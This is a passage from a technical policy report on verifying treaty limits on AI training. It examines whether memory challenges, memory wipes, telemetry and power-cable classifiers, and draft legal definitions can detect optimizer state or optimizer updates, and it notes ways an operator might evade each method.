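Watching the weights for changes, which Scher and Thiergart rated as medium feasibility, may be simpler than looking for moments. One possible method uses a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if any of the data changes. An inference server loads its weights once, so their hash should stay the same until the operator installs a new model. A training step would change the hash even if the operator used plain SGD. However, the operator could show the verifier an untouched model while training another one elsewhere in memory, so the verifier also has to account for the rest of the memory.

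### Leaving no room for anything else

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a memory challenge, which is a timed question to a machine about its own contents. The verifier first stores random data on the machine, then asks for parts of it at unpredictable moments. Random data cannot be compressed, so the operator can only free up memory by moving the data elsewhere, which makes the machine take longer to answer.

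Monfared and colleagues tested this on an H100. They put a 60 GB block of random data in the chip's own memory and had the chip run a calculation that accessed parts of the block in an unpredictable order. They then repeated the test with the block in the server's ordinary memory, which the chip can reach only over a slower link. Over 550 measurements, the two sets of response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds, with no overlap.

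They also ran the test while language models of several sizes were using the chip. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit in the chip's memory alongside the block, so part of the block spilled into the server's memory and the response was noticeably late. The test therefore detects a shortage of memory, whatever the cause. A large model that only served requests would trigger it, and a small model being trained might not.

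The test has other limits that matter for a treaty. The block occupied three-quarters of the chip's 80 GB, which leaves little room for permitted work. The test also did not fill the server's ordinary memory, where an operator could offload optimizer state. Monfared and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a different type of chip computed the answer, but it would not detect a substitute H100, and a large operator has thousands of identical chips. They also did not measure how often the test would give a false alarm or miss a violation.

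Finding out which server holds the data requires much finer timing. Cankaya gives 70–200 nanoseconds for reading a server's own memory and 1,000–2,000 for fetching data from another server over a fast network. He estimates that a well-designed probe could measure this difference, but to his knowledge nobody has demonstrated it over a network. Most existing methods need a probe very close to the memory, so every server might need its own.

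### Wiping a whole machine

A verifier can avoid some of these problems by filling all the memory at once during a break in normal work, which destroys whatever was there. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey reports on experiments with this method at the engineering company Amodo Design. The wipe has to cover the chips, server memory and disks simultaneously, or the operator could move data between them to avoid losing it.

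In the simplest version, the verifier sends random data to the machine over the network. A rack needs about 500 TB, which would take two to three hours to send at 400 gigabits per second. Amodo instead had the machine generate the data from a short seed. This saves network time, but the operator could cheat by keeping only the seed and regenerating any data the verifier asked for.

Amodo closed this loophole by making regeneration slow. The machine fills its memory with numbers called labels, and computes each label from earlier ones:

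$$L(n) = H\big(n, L(p_1), \dots, L(p_k)\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $n$ is the label's position, and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the positions of the labels it depends on. A cheater who discarded a label would have to rebuild a long chain of others to recover it. The verifier asks only for labels that take at least $\gamma$ hashes to rebuild, and sets a time limit in which the machine can compute only $q$ hashes. If $q$ is smaller than $\gamma$, the machine can answer in time only if it has stored the label.

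Amodo's server processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second, so with a limit of one millisecond, $q$ was 40,900. The team set $\gamma$ at 65,536. A cheater who could hash about 1.6 times as fast would beat this setting. The verifier could raise $\gamma$, but the wipe would take longer because the machine would compute and discard more labels. In one early calculation, filling 130 GiB (about 140 GB) required 9.1 trillion labels, of which only 4.4 billion were usable, and would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made this much faster.

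From tests on H200 chips, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system, excluding disks, would take 43 minutes. Doing this daily would take up 3% of the operator's serving time. Disks are far slower to wipe. Amodo's 1 TB drive was supposed to write 4,000 MB per second but averaged 160 MiB per second and took more than an hour and a half to fill. For a GB200 system with 15 TB of disks, samdorey projects that a wipe would take over 24 hours. Doing that weekly would take up at least a seventh of the operator's time. Nobody has wiped a full rack, and writing to several drives in parallel or keeping the disks outside the rack might reduce the downtime.

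A memory wipe always misses some memory because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry it out. samdorey expects this to be less than 1 GiB, but in a cluster of 1,024 chips in trays of four, 1 GiB per tray adds up to 275 GB. This is too little for the 840 GB of moments and master weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, but enough for the model's 16-bit weights and the about 4 GB of state that SCALE needs. In practice, the operating system would occupy much of this space. Solid-state drives also have spare capacity that ordinary software cannot reach, and Cankaya lists the possible uses of such leftover storage as an open question.

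A wipe exposes almost no secrets, because the verifier reads back only data that it chose. It also erases the weights of an undeclared model along with any moments, so switching to plain SGD would not help the operator. But the operator must have no chance to copy the data elsewhere first, and 840 GB can leave the machine in 17 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. Both samdorey and Cankaya therefore combine wipes with network monitoring. Inspectors also need a complete list of everything that can store data, including network switches, and must check for hidden drives.

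### Searching for checkpoints

For declared training runs, Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of the checkpoints, data and settings needed to repeat each run. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. Because the registry would hold a developer's most valuable secrets, they suggest keeping it encrypted except inside a data centre that both sides trust.

Cankaya suggests giving an independent body only the hashes of checkpoints. A hash does not reveal a file's contents, but the operator cannot later change the file without detection. In his design for auditing data-centre records, the verifier picks hashes at random and the operator must load the matching data into an isolated room, where each side's computers examine it. The verifier could use the same procedure to check for optimizer moments. Encryption would not help the operator, because failing to produce data that match the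 hash counts as failing the audit. This approach needs no new chips, but Cankaya's system as a whole is a working draft that nobody has built.

Neither proposal would let inspectors find checkpoints from an undeclared run. They could search the disks, but an encrypted checkpoint looks like any other encrypted file. They could also monitor the network for large transfers to storage. The device described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) records traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so it would miss a checkpoint saved inside the building. According to the paper, extra taps on the internal network could capture the data used in computation directly. Cankaya expects the internal links to carry so much data that the taps would have to record random samples. Engineers are still testing whether the optical equipment works at such speeds.

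Traffic between clusters may not include optimizer state. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software company Cursor used reinforcement learning to train a coding model with about a trillion parameters. After each step, the training cluster uploaded the changes in the weights, and other clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them to generate the model's next practice answers. The changes compressed to a few gigabytes, whereas a full 16-bit copy of the weights would take about 2 TB. An inspector at an answer-generating cluster could find ordinary inference software and no optimizer state, even though the machines were helping to train a model.

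### What does it cost to delete the state?

Once a run ends, the operator can delete all the optimizer state and still use the model, losing only the ability to resume the run exactly where it stopped. An inspector who arrives a week later would find only weights, as on any inference server. An inspector who finds no optimizer state can therefore infer little about the machine's past use.

Deleting optimizer state during a run sets training back, but there is little good evidence on how much. *The Optimizer State Bug* (Robin, 2026) is a single developer's anecdote, not a controlled test. It describes a fault in the loading code that restored a model's weights without AdamW's moments. The loss had been about 1.1 to 1.3 before the stop, was 2.68 when training resumed, and was still 1.92 after 50 steps. Robin estimates that the first moment takes about 30 steps to rebuild and the second 60 to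 100.

The missing moments probably do not explain the whole jump. A program normally computes the first loss after a restart before it changes any weights, so that loss depends on the weights and the batch, not the optimizer state. A first loss of 2.68 suggests that something else had changed too. Robin also reports that an earlier attempt to resume had scrambled the weights.

Other evidence suggests that discarding optimizer state can do little harm to training. In tests by Glentis and colleagues, a stabilized version of Adam beat plain Adam at every model size, even though it periodically resets its momentum. However, it was designed to cope with resets, so the result may not apply when an operator deletes both moments from an ordinary AdamW run at short notice.

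The extra computation also depends on how often the operator has to delete the optimizer state. If a run takes 100,000 steps over 100 days and each deletion wastes 100 steps, deleting the state before weekly inspections would add about 1.4% to the computation, and deleting it before daily inspections would add 10%. If each deletion wasted 500 steps, the figures would be 7% and 50%. Only the 50% figure exceeds the 20% that Scher and Thiergart think a well-resourced country could absorb.

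With a minute's warning, the operator might avoid even this setback by copying the moments to encrypted storage elsewhere and loading them back after the inspectors leave. A visiting inspector would rarely be fast enough to prevent this. Hardware already installed beside the chips could take a snapshot without warning, but it would need the trusted processors that are still under development.

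## Do power and telemetry measurements detect the state or the update?

Power and telemetry measurements show how hard a chip is working and how much memory it uses, but not what the memory contains. Three studies from 2026 used them to distinguish training from other work, with good results in small tests. The evidence suggests that the signal comes mainly from the activity of training, including the optimizer update, and not from stored moments. If so, a power meter could detect training that a search for optimizer state would miss. Nobody seems to have confirmed this by changing the optimizer and repeating the measurement.

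### What the chip reports about itself

NVIDIA's chips report telemetry, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, without slowing their work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip. The 162 programs they ran included language-model training and inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, for a total of 1,404 runs. They fitted a random forest, a classifier in which hundreds of decision trees vote, to 166 numbers calculated from each 30-second window of readings.

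On held-out runs, the classifier identified whether a window came from training with 98.2% accuracy. It misclassified about 3% of non-training windows as training. If one chip in a thousand were doing forbidden training, as in the earlier example, checking one window per chip would wrongly flag about 31 chips for each one it correctly flagged.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and refitting the classifier to detect it. They tested 20 families of disguise, each time with a classifier trained only on the other families. Detection averaged 95.2% for disguises designed without access to the classifier. For two families whose designers could study an earlier version of the classifier, it fell to 87% for one and 43% for the other, which disguised LoRA training. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every instance, so the low figures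 apply to a verifier who has not anticipated the method.

Two of the nine readings measure the amount of memory in use and how busy the memory is. They supply roughly a fifth of the 166 numbers. Rahman and Tajdari do not report the accuracy without these two readings, so their contribution is unknown, but the design of the version meant for deployment gives a clue. Its first stage separates AI from other work and uses the peak amount of memory. Its second stage separates training from inference and ignores absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed, so that it does not learn the traits of particular chips and models. It uses only patterns over time, such as how much memory use grows in the first 30 seconds, so it would not detect that a chip was holding data four times the size of the served model.

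Using very little memory hid most training runs from the original classifier, which caught only 18% of them. After being fitted to other disguises, but not this one, the classifier caught 98.2%. It also caught all the runs that combined low memory use with other measures. Training can therefore be recognisable even when it uses little memory. But Rahman and Tajdari do not say whether these runs used a different optimizer or saved memory in some other way.

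All these results assume the readings are genuine, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need tamper-resistant hardware to read the counters, a signed channel to the verifier and a protected copy of the classifier. In *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a later project description on the funding site Manifund, Rahman acknowledges that flaws in NVIDIA's software, or in any operating system running alongside it, could let an operator fake the readings, and he plans to add physical sensors.

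A small experiment in the original study shows why sensors might help. Rahman and Tajdari put a smart plug on one desktop computer and ran 49 programs. During ordinary work, each extra watt that the graphics card reported added about 0.97 watts at the wall. Some disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder, and the plug recorded this extra load while the card's telemetry missed it.

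### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the operator's software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and sampling it ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Accuracy was still about 95% when they cut the sampling rate to 38,000 a second, so a verifier might be able to use simpler equipment.

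Training stood out most during the optimizer update. The current drops briefly during the update, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect this is because the chip spends more of that time moving data than calculating. Their classifier, fitted to other disguises, caught only 48–88% of disguised LoRA training. Adding a rule to detect the drop raised this to 98–100%.

However, the classifier could recognise training even when the update did not have its usual shape. One of the other three disguises altered the update, and the classifier caught every recording of it without having seen any disguise before.

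The four disguises also reduced training throughput by 28–69%, so the same amount of training would take 39–226% more chip time. Even the smallest slowdown exceeds Scher and Thiergart's 20%. But Gargiulo and Kulp tried only four disguises, and a determined operator would look for one that slows training less.

The inference in these recordings was also unusually simple. Each model ran forward passes over complete texts, as a server does when it reads a prompt, and never generated tokens one at a time. During token generation, the chip also mostly moves data, so a server that alternates between reading prompts and generating answers might produce quiet phases too.

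Kimpson later tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. The one they fitted to disguised training labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other labelled only 2.4% of those windows as training, but missed all of one hidden training run that shared a chip with inference. A verifier could not have known which error to expect, so the 97% figure may not hold for other software or models.

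### Looking for anything undeclared

Kimpson took a different approach that needs no examples of training. The verifier records the work the operator has declared, fits a model to those recordings, and raises an alarm when the current looks different. He tested this on one H200 with a 168-million-parameter language model and 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle.

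The test day included 188 scored episodes of training hidden in declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so the other 141 are the clearest evidence of detection.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time. Even if the rate held for busy chips, a site with 10,000 of them would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause, but Kimpson did not test this approach.

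The method also depends heavily on the recordings used to fit the model. When Kimpson fitted a model to one short recording, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. If an operator ran training while the verifier was recording, the monitor could miss later training and give no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording, repeat it over several sessions and regularly test the monitor on work known to be training.

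An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The monitor also flagged every window of training runs that discarded all their updates and so never changed the model. The current therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned anything or whether its optimizer keeps moments.

### How long does an update last?

If memory bandwidth limits the update, the time it takes depends on how many bytes the chip has to move for each weight. NVIDIA's *H200 GPU datasheet* (2024) lists a memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second and a capacity of 141 GB.

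In the standard 16-byte arrangement described earlier, Adam reads the 32-bit master weight, the two 32-bit moments and the 16-bit gradient, or 14 bytes. It then writes a new master weight, two new moments and a 16-bit copy of the weight, which is another 14 bytes. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the update takes about

$$\frac{14 \times 10^9 \times 28 \text{ bytes}}{4.8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes per second}} \approx 0.082 \text{ seconds}$$

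Plain SGD with 16-bit numbers reads the weight and the gradient and writes the new weight, or 6 bytes in all. Adam with 16-bit moments and no master weight falls in between:

| Update rule | Bytes moved per weight | Time for 14 billion weights | Memory for weights, gradients and state | Fits in 141 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 32-bit moments and master weights | 28 | 82 ms | 224 GB | No |
| Adam, 16-bit throughout | 14 | 41 ms | 112 GB | Yes, with 29 GB to spare |
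| Plain SGD, 16-bit throughout | 6 | 18 ms | 56 GB | Yes |

These estimates assume that one chip updates the whole model, moves each number once at the full rated speed, and does the arithmetic while moving the data. Real programs run below the rated speed and may go over the data more than once, so actual updates would probably take longer. The first row is also hypothetical because the data would not fit in a single H200's memory.

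Plain SGD would shorten the update to between a fifth and a half of the length of Adam's but would not eliminate it, because the chip still has to read every gradient and rewrite every weight. Gargiulo and Kulp averaged the current over 20 milliseconds to look for the drop, and an 18-millisecond update would nearly fill that window. Their rule might therefore detect plain SGD on a model of this size if the current fell as far as it did in their recordings.

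The drop would also take up a smaller share of the step. In one of their settings, a 14-billion-parameter model took 1.24 seconds to process 8,192 tokens and update its weights. An update of 82 milliseconds would be 7% of that time, one of 41 milliseconds would be 3%, and one of 18 milliseconds would be a little over 1%.

Muon's update could look very different because it uses matrix multiplications. Five rounds of the simple form described earlier take about 100,000 operations per weight on a matrix whose shorter side is 5,000. The forward and backward passes take six operations per weight for each token, or about 49,000 per weight for a batch of 8,192 tokens. At that batch size, the update would be the busiest part of the step instead of the quietest, and a rule based on a drop in current might miss it. With a batch of four million tokens, the update's extra arithmetic would add only about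 0.4% to the step.

### Signs that the moments are not the cause

LoRA offers the best evidence that the drop in current does not measure optimizer state. In Gargiulo and Kulp's disguised LoRA recordings, the update took about 50 milliseconds, or 1% of the five seconds. But if LoRA trained 0.25% of a 14-billion-parameter model, as in the rank-16 example earlier, Adam would move only about 1 GB, which takes 0.2 milliseconds. Even with ten times as many trained weights, this would take only 2 milliseconds.

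Something else must have filled most of the 50 milliseconds, most likely the short delay before each operation starts, since LoRA has hundreds of small matrices to update. An optimizer without moments would have many of the same delays, so an inspector who saw a long drop could not conclude that the chip held a lot of state.

Kimpson's results with a small model support the same conclusion. By the formula above, Adam's update of 168 million weights would take about 1 millisecond, and plain SGD's about 0.2 milliseconds. His method summarises the current in 2-millisecond frames, so it would barely register either update, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with training. Delays probably lengthened these updates too, but the forward and backward passes fill most of a training step and may have been unusual enough to be flagged without the update.

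Telemetry reported once a second is even less likely to detect the update directly. When Yang (2023) repeatedly ran the same 325-millisecond program on an A100, NVIDIA's monitoring tool gave power readings anywhere from 80 to 200 watts. An update of 18 or 82 milliseconds is much shorter. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier more likely detects slower patterns, such as regular repetition and rising memory use at the start of a run.

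One of their results does leave open the possibility that the size of the update matters. When the earlier classifier was used, disguised LoRA training was detected 43% of the time, compared with 87% for disguised training of a whole model. LoRA has far fewer moments, which might suggest that moments help detection. But it also produces fewer gradients and changes fewer weights, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the state.

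### Can an operator hide the energy?

Rahman and Tajdari emphasise energy. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text should take roughly three times as much energy as only reading it. They consider this extra energy physically unavoidable, however the training is disguised. If they are right, the same is true of plain SGD, because every method that uses gradients needs the backward pass.

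A verifier who does not know how many tokens a chip processed cannot calculate the energy per token. A chip that processes three times as much text without training can use about as much energy as one that trains. Average load does not reliably identify training either. Of the 286 non-training tasks Rahman and Tajdari tested, 101 did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does. Their classifier therefore uses changes over time.

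The energy needed for each operation also varies. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the operator declares some work and the verifier has a perfect power meter. The question is how much extra work the meter could fail to reveal. As a share of the machine's declared capacity, the energy budget allows at most

$$\beta = h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + \frac{\Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}\,C}$$

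Here $h$ is the share of capacity the declared work uses, and $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation. The lowest energy use per hidden operation is $r_{\text{hidden}}$, $\Delta E$ is the uncertainty about energy used for things like cooling, and $C$ is the number of operations the machine could perform in the period. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

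Suppose that declared work takes up half the machine's capacity and uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy per operation, while hidden work uses 0.8. If we ignore the second term, β is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.25. The operator could do the declared work at 0.8 units per operation and use the energy saved to run hidden work equal to a quarter of the machine's capacity, without exceeding the energy that the declared work alone might use.

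Using measurements from A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity at the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. They also built a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity. The limit fell to 5.9%, which is the work of 590 chips at a 10,000-chip site, only when the verifier had much more information and could re-run the declared work under known conditions.

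Total energy therefore limits hidden training much less than Rahman and Tajdari suggest, at least when the verifier has only a meter. The timing of the power draw is more useful than its total.

### Which optimizers did the studies use?

None of the three detection papers names an optimizer in its main text. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson have published their recordings, and Rahman and Tajdari have published their code, so other researchers may be able to find out which optimizers were used.

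Gargiulo and Kulp could not have used the standard form of Adam for 11 of the 17 models they fine-tuned. They trained every model on one chip with 141 GB of memory. Standard Adam needs 16 bytes per weight, so any model with more than 8.8 billion parameters would exceed that limit.

The largest model has 21 billion parameters. Standard Adam would need 336 GB for it, including 168 GB for the moments. Storing the weights, gradients and both moments in 16 bits would still take 168 GB. The optimizer state in this run was therefore probably smaller than two 16-bit moments per weight. The run might have used 8-bit moments, a single moment or no moments at all.

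Offloading is unlikely to explain how the run fitted. Gargiulo and Kulp chose their batch sizes so that a full step would fit in the chip's own memory. One complete cycle for the 21-billion-parameter model, including the update, took 1.06 seconds. Fetching 168 GB of moments from server memory over the chip's 128 GB-per-second link would take 1.3 seconds, not counting the time to send the new values back.

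The classifier fitted to disguised training detected all the undisguised training, including on models that were not in the data it was fitted to. Detection therefore does not require full-size moments, but it might still require small ones, because the results do not show that any run was completely stateless.

No published study seems to have varied the optimizer to test whether these measurements detect the state or the update. A simple experiment would train the same models on the same batches with AdamW, Muon and plain SGD, and include runs that compute gradients but skip the update. A classifier fitted to the AdamW runs could then be tested on the others. If it detected plain SGD as often as AdamW, moments would be irrelevant to detection. If it also detected the runs without an update, the forward and backward passes would be enough for detection.

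Such an experiment should not take long. All 510 of Gargiulo and Kulp's undisguised training recordings total less than 43 minutes, although loading the models took extra time. If the update turned out to be essential for detection, a verifier would need to test Muon and plain SGD separately, because Muon may make the update busier and plain SGD makes it shorter.

### From one chip to a data centre

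The update may be much harder to see in a large training run, because sharding gives each chip only a slice of the model to update. If 1,024 chips share the update of a 70-billion-parameter model, each handles about 68 million weights. With standard Adam, each chip's update takes 0.4 milliseconds at the H200's rated speed.

The forward and backward passes take far longer than the update. With a batch of 4.2 million tokens, each chip processes 4,096 tokens per step, which would take about three seconds at the pace of the 14-billion-parameter model above. The update would take up about 0.01% of the step. A drop that short could lower a 20-millisecond average by at most 2%, whereas every version of Gargiulo and Kulp's rule required a fall of at least 31%. Their test was easier because one chip updated the whole model.

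Large runs have another quiet phase, when the chips stop calculating to exchange gradients and new weights. This creates the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for in a data centre's power draw. In their model, a cluster alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, and its power draw falls by roughly 30% during communication. Their method tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down.

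The meter needs only two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. That rate is far too slow to detect even an 82-millisecond update, and the simulated power data do not include the update as a separate phase. At this scale, the method detects neither the state nor the update. The method should also work for plain SGD, since the chips have to combine their gradients whatever the optimizer does next. It might not work for training that does not run in synchronized steps, which Kimpson and colleagues did not test.

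The rhythm comes almost entirely from chips working together. Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed a single A100's power draw by only a few watts out of about 370, or 0.4%. The probe on the cable and the meter on the building therefore detect different things, and good results with one do not show that the other would work.

Other activities can produce a similar rhythm. Large batches of inference requests can repeat at regular intervals, and the A100's power management created a slow oscillation whenever its load varied. Permitted fine-tuning also has a rhythm, and the method cannot measure the size of a training run. A site that declared a small amount of training would need another way to show that it was not doing more.

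Equipment that smooths a data centre's power draw could also hide the rhythm from a meter at the building's entrance. Operators may install such equipment to benefit the electricity grid, so its presence would not be suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues suggest adding a meter between the equipment and the chips.

Kimpson and colleagues used published measurements of real systems for the training part of their simulation, but they designed the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real measurements. Companies keep the power records of large data centres private. The *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* from NLR, a US government energy laboratory, includes measured power for training and inference on different numbers of machines, which could help researchers check the simulation. However, the dataset's examples of whole data centres are also simulated.

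None of the studies has measured anything close to a frontier training run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips, and their largest trained model had 70 billion parameters. They detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips, but the rate was much lower for some disguises on one chip. Detection was better on several chips because communication between them gave the classifier more data. This suggests that larger runs may be easier to detect, but nobody has yet measured a large cluster whose operator was trying to hide training.

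## How would a legal test be worded, and whom would it catch or miss?

The main current rules on AI training measure computation and don't cover what an optimizer stores, so drafters would have to write an optimizer-state test from scratch. A test that named only Adam's moments would miss methods developers already use for frontier models. A test broad enough to cover every method would also cover routine fine-tuning, small scientific models and even stored training data.

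### What current rules count

The rules count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on three trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement from MIRI | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring |
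| EU guidelines | 10²³, if the model generates certain kinds of output | The model probably counts as general-purpose |
| Draft agreement from MIRI | 10²⁴ | The agreement prohibits the training |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes a systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The developer has to meet transparency and reporting duties |

The 10²³ figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Both conditions are only indicative. A model that only forecasts the weather falls outside the rules even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the same figure in July 2026.

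For models without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute as "the total amount of compute directly contributing to parameter updates". Of all these rules, this wording comes closest to describing the optimizer update. But it counts the work of changing the weights, regardless of how much optimizer state is stored, so training the same model on the same text with Adam or plain SGD gives nearly the same total. For the 10²⁵ threshold, developers must also count other work that improved the model, such as generating private training data. They may leave out the work of recomputing activations to save memory, so a shortage of memory doesn't raise their legal total. Under an optimizer-state test, a choice about memory could decide whether the rule applies at all.

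California's law covers a model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, uses almost the same words, and neither state defines "train". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

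The first version of New York's RAISE Act required compute costs above $100 million as well as 10²⁶ operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. JD Supra reports that the bill also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a larger one. That provision gave drafters a legal precedent for covering models made with little computation, but legislators amended the definition within months and dropped both tests.

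The European Commission counts a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission writes in its *General FAQ* that it expects most fine-tuning to fall below that threshold. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

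The last rule comes from a proposed treaty led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Besides setting the two FLOP thresholds, the treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip ran at half its rated 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, 16 chips would need about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴.

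Scher and colleagues would begin chip monitoring by determining whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. A test based on optimizer state would be most useful at this point, because a FLOP threshold limits the amount of training but doesn't help inspectors recognise when training is happening.

### Three drafts

A clause could name the data that today's standard optimizer keeps. This version is the Adam draft:

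> An operator is training a neural network if it holds, for weights of the network, both a running average of past gradients and a running average of their squares.

The per-weight draft covers other optimizers that keep a separate number for each weight:

> An operator is training a neural network if it holds any statistic of past gradients that has a separate value for individual weights and carries over from one weight update to the next.

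The any-data draft tries to cover every method:

> An operator is training a neural network if it holds any data, other than the weights, for the purpose of guiding later changes to the weights.

Seven cases show how the drafts differ, assuming the agreement uses MIRI's two thresholds. The first three are prohibited runs that each train a 70-billion-parameter model on three trillion tokens, one with Adam, one with Adafactor without momentum, and one with plain SGD. In the fourth, a company adapts a permitted model of the same size with LoRA and Adam, on ten million tokens. This takes at most 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than one two-thousandth of the level at which training needs approval. The fifth is a university's weather model with 50 million parameters, trained with Adam. The sixth is an Adam checkpoint that a developer archived before the agreement began.

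The last case is a served model built on Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024. A Titans model contains a small neural network that acts as its memory, and it keeps changing that network's weights while it reads. For each token, the program calculates how badly the memory predicts the information it should store, takes the gradient $g_t$ of that error, and updates the memory's weights $w_t$:

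$$u_t = \beta_t u_{t-1} - \eta_t g_t, \qquad w_t = (1-\alpha_t)\, w_{t-1} + u_t$$

This is SGD with momentum, except that the momentum's decay rate $\beta_t$ and the learning rate $\eta_t$ can vary from token to token, and a third rate, $\alpha_t$, makes the memory gradually forget. The momentum $u_t$ has one number for each of the memory's weights. The rest of the model stays fixed.

| Case | Under the agreement | Adam draft | Per-weight draft | Any-data draft |
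|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large run with Adam | Prohibited | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Large run with Adafactor, no momentum | Prohibited | Missed | Caught, but only through its vectors | Caught |
| Large run with plain SGD | Prohibited | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| LoRA tuning with Adam | Permitted | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Small weather model with Adam | Permitted | Caught | Caught | Caught |
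| Archived Adam checkpoint | Permitted | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Served Titans model | Permitted | Not caught | Caught | Caught |

The Adam draft and the per-weight draft are each right in two of the seven cases. The any-data draft is right in three, but only because it catches everything. The cases are deliberately awkward, so these scores don't show how often each draft would be wrong in practice. If almost every prohibited run used Adam, as developers' pre-treaty habits would suggest, the Adam draft would miss few of them.

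But those habits are already changing. The Adam draft would catch a Muon run like those behind DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 only if the run used AdamW for its vocabulary layers. An operator could escape by using a one-moment optimizer for those layers too. An operator who wanted to keep two numbers per weight could instead use AdaMax, a variant in Kingma and Ba's original Adam paper that replaces the average of squared gradients with a slowly decaying maximum. AdaMax uses as much memory as Adam, but the draft would not cover it because a decaying maximum is not an average.

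The per-weight draft closes this gap and also covers Muon. It catches the Adafactor run because Adafactor keeps a full second moment for the scaling vectors between layers and uses row and column sums only for matrices. In the 70-billion-parameter model, that second moment is about 1.3 million numbers, which an operator could easily eliminate by updating the vectors with plain SGD.

Only the any-data draft would cover training with plain SGD. Plain SGD keeps no statistics, but most runs store other data that affects later changes to the weights, including the training text and a step counter that sets the learning rate. For the same reason, the draft would also cover a company that only serves a model but saves its users' conversations to train the next one.

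### Do master weights and gradients count?

All three drafts exclude the weights, but it is unclear whether that exclusion covers the 32-bit master weights. California's definition helps somewhat. It defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Adam's moments don't meet the second condition because the model never uses them to answer a request. The master weights probably meet it, because the program makes the 16-bit weights from them.

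Counting master weights as optimizer state would let the rule catch plain SGD in mixed precision, but an operator could avoid keeping a master copy by training with 16-bit weights and random rounding. The rule would also wrongly catch a server that stored a finished model at full precision, which takes 280 GB for 70 billion parameters. Newer formats are harder to classify. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues split the master weight into a 16-bit weight and an 8-bit correction, and a drafter would have to decide whether the correction is part of the weight.

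A training program normally stores the gradient in a buffer, uses it to change the weights, and then sets the buffer to zero. Many programs add up gradients from several batches before changing the weights, because one large batch would not fit in memory. A rule covering data kept between batches would therefore catch plain SGD with this technique but not without it. The per-weight draft avoids this problem by referring to changes of the weights instead of batches.

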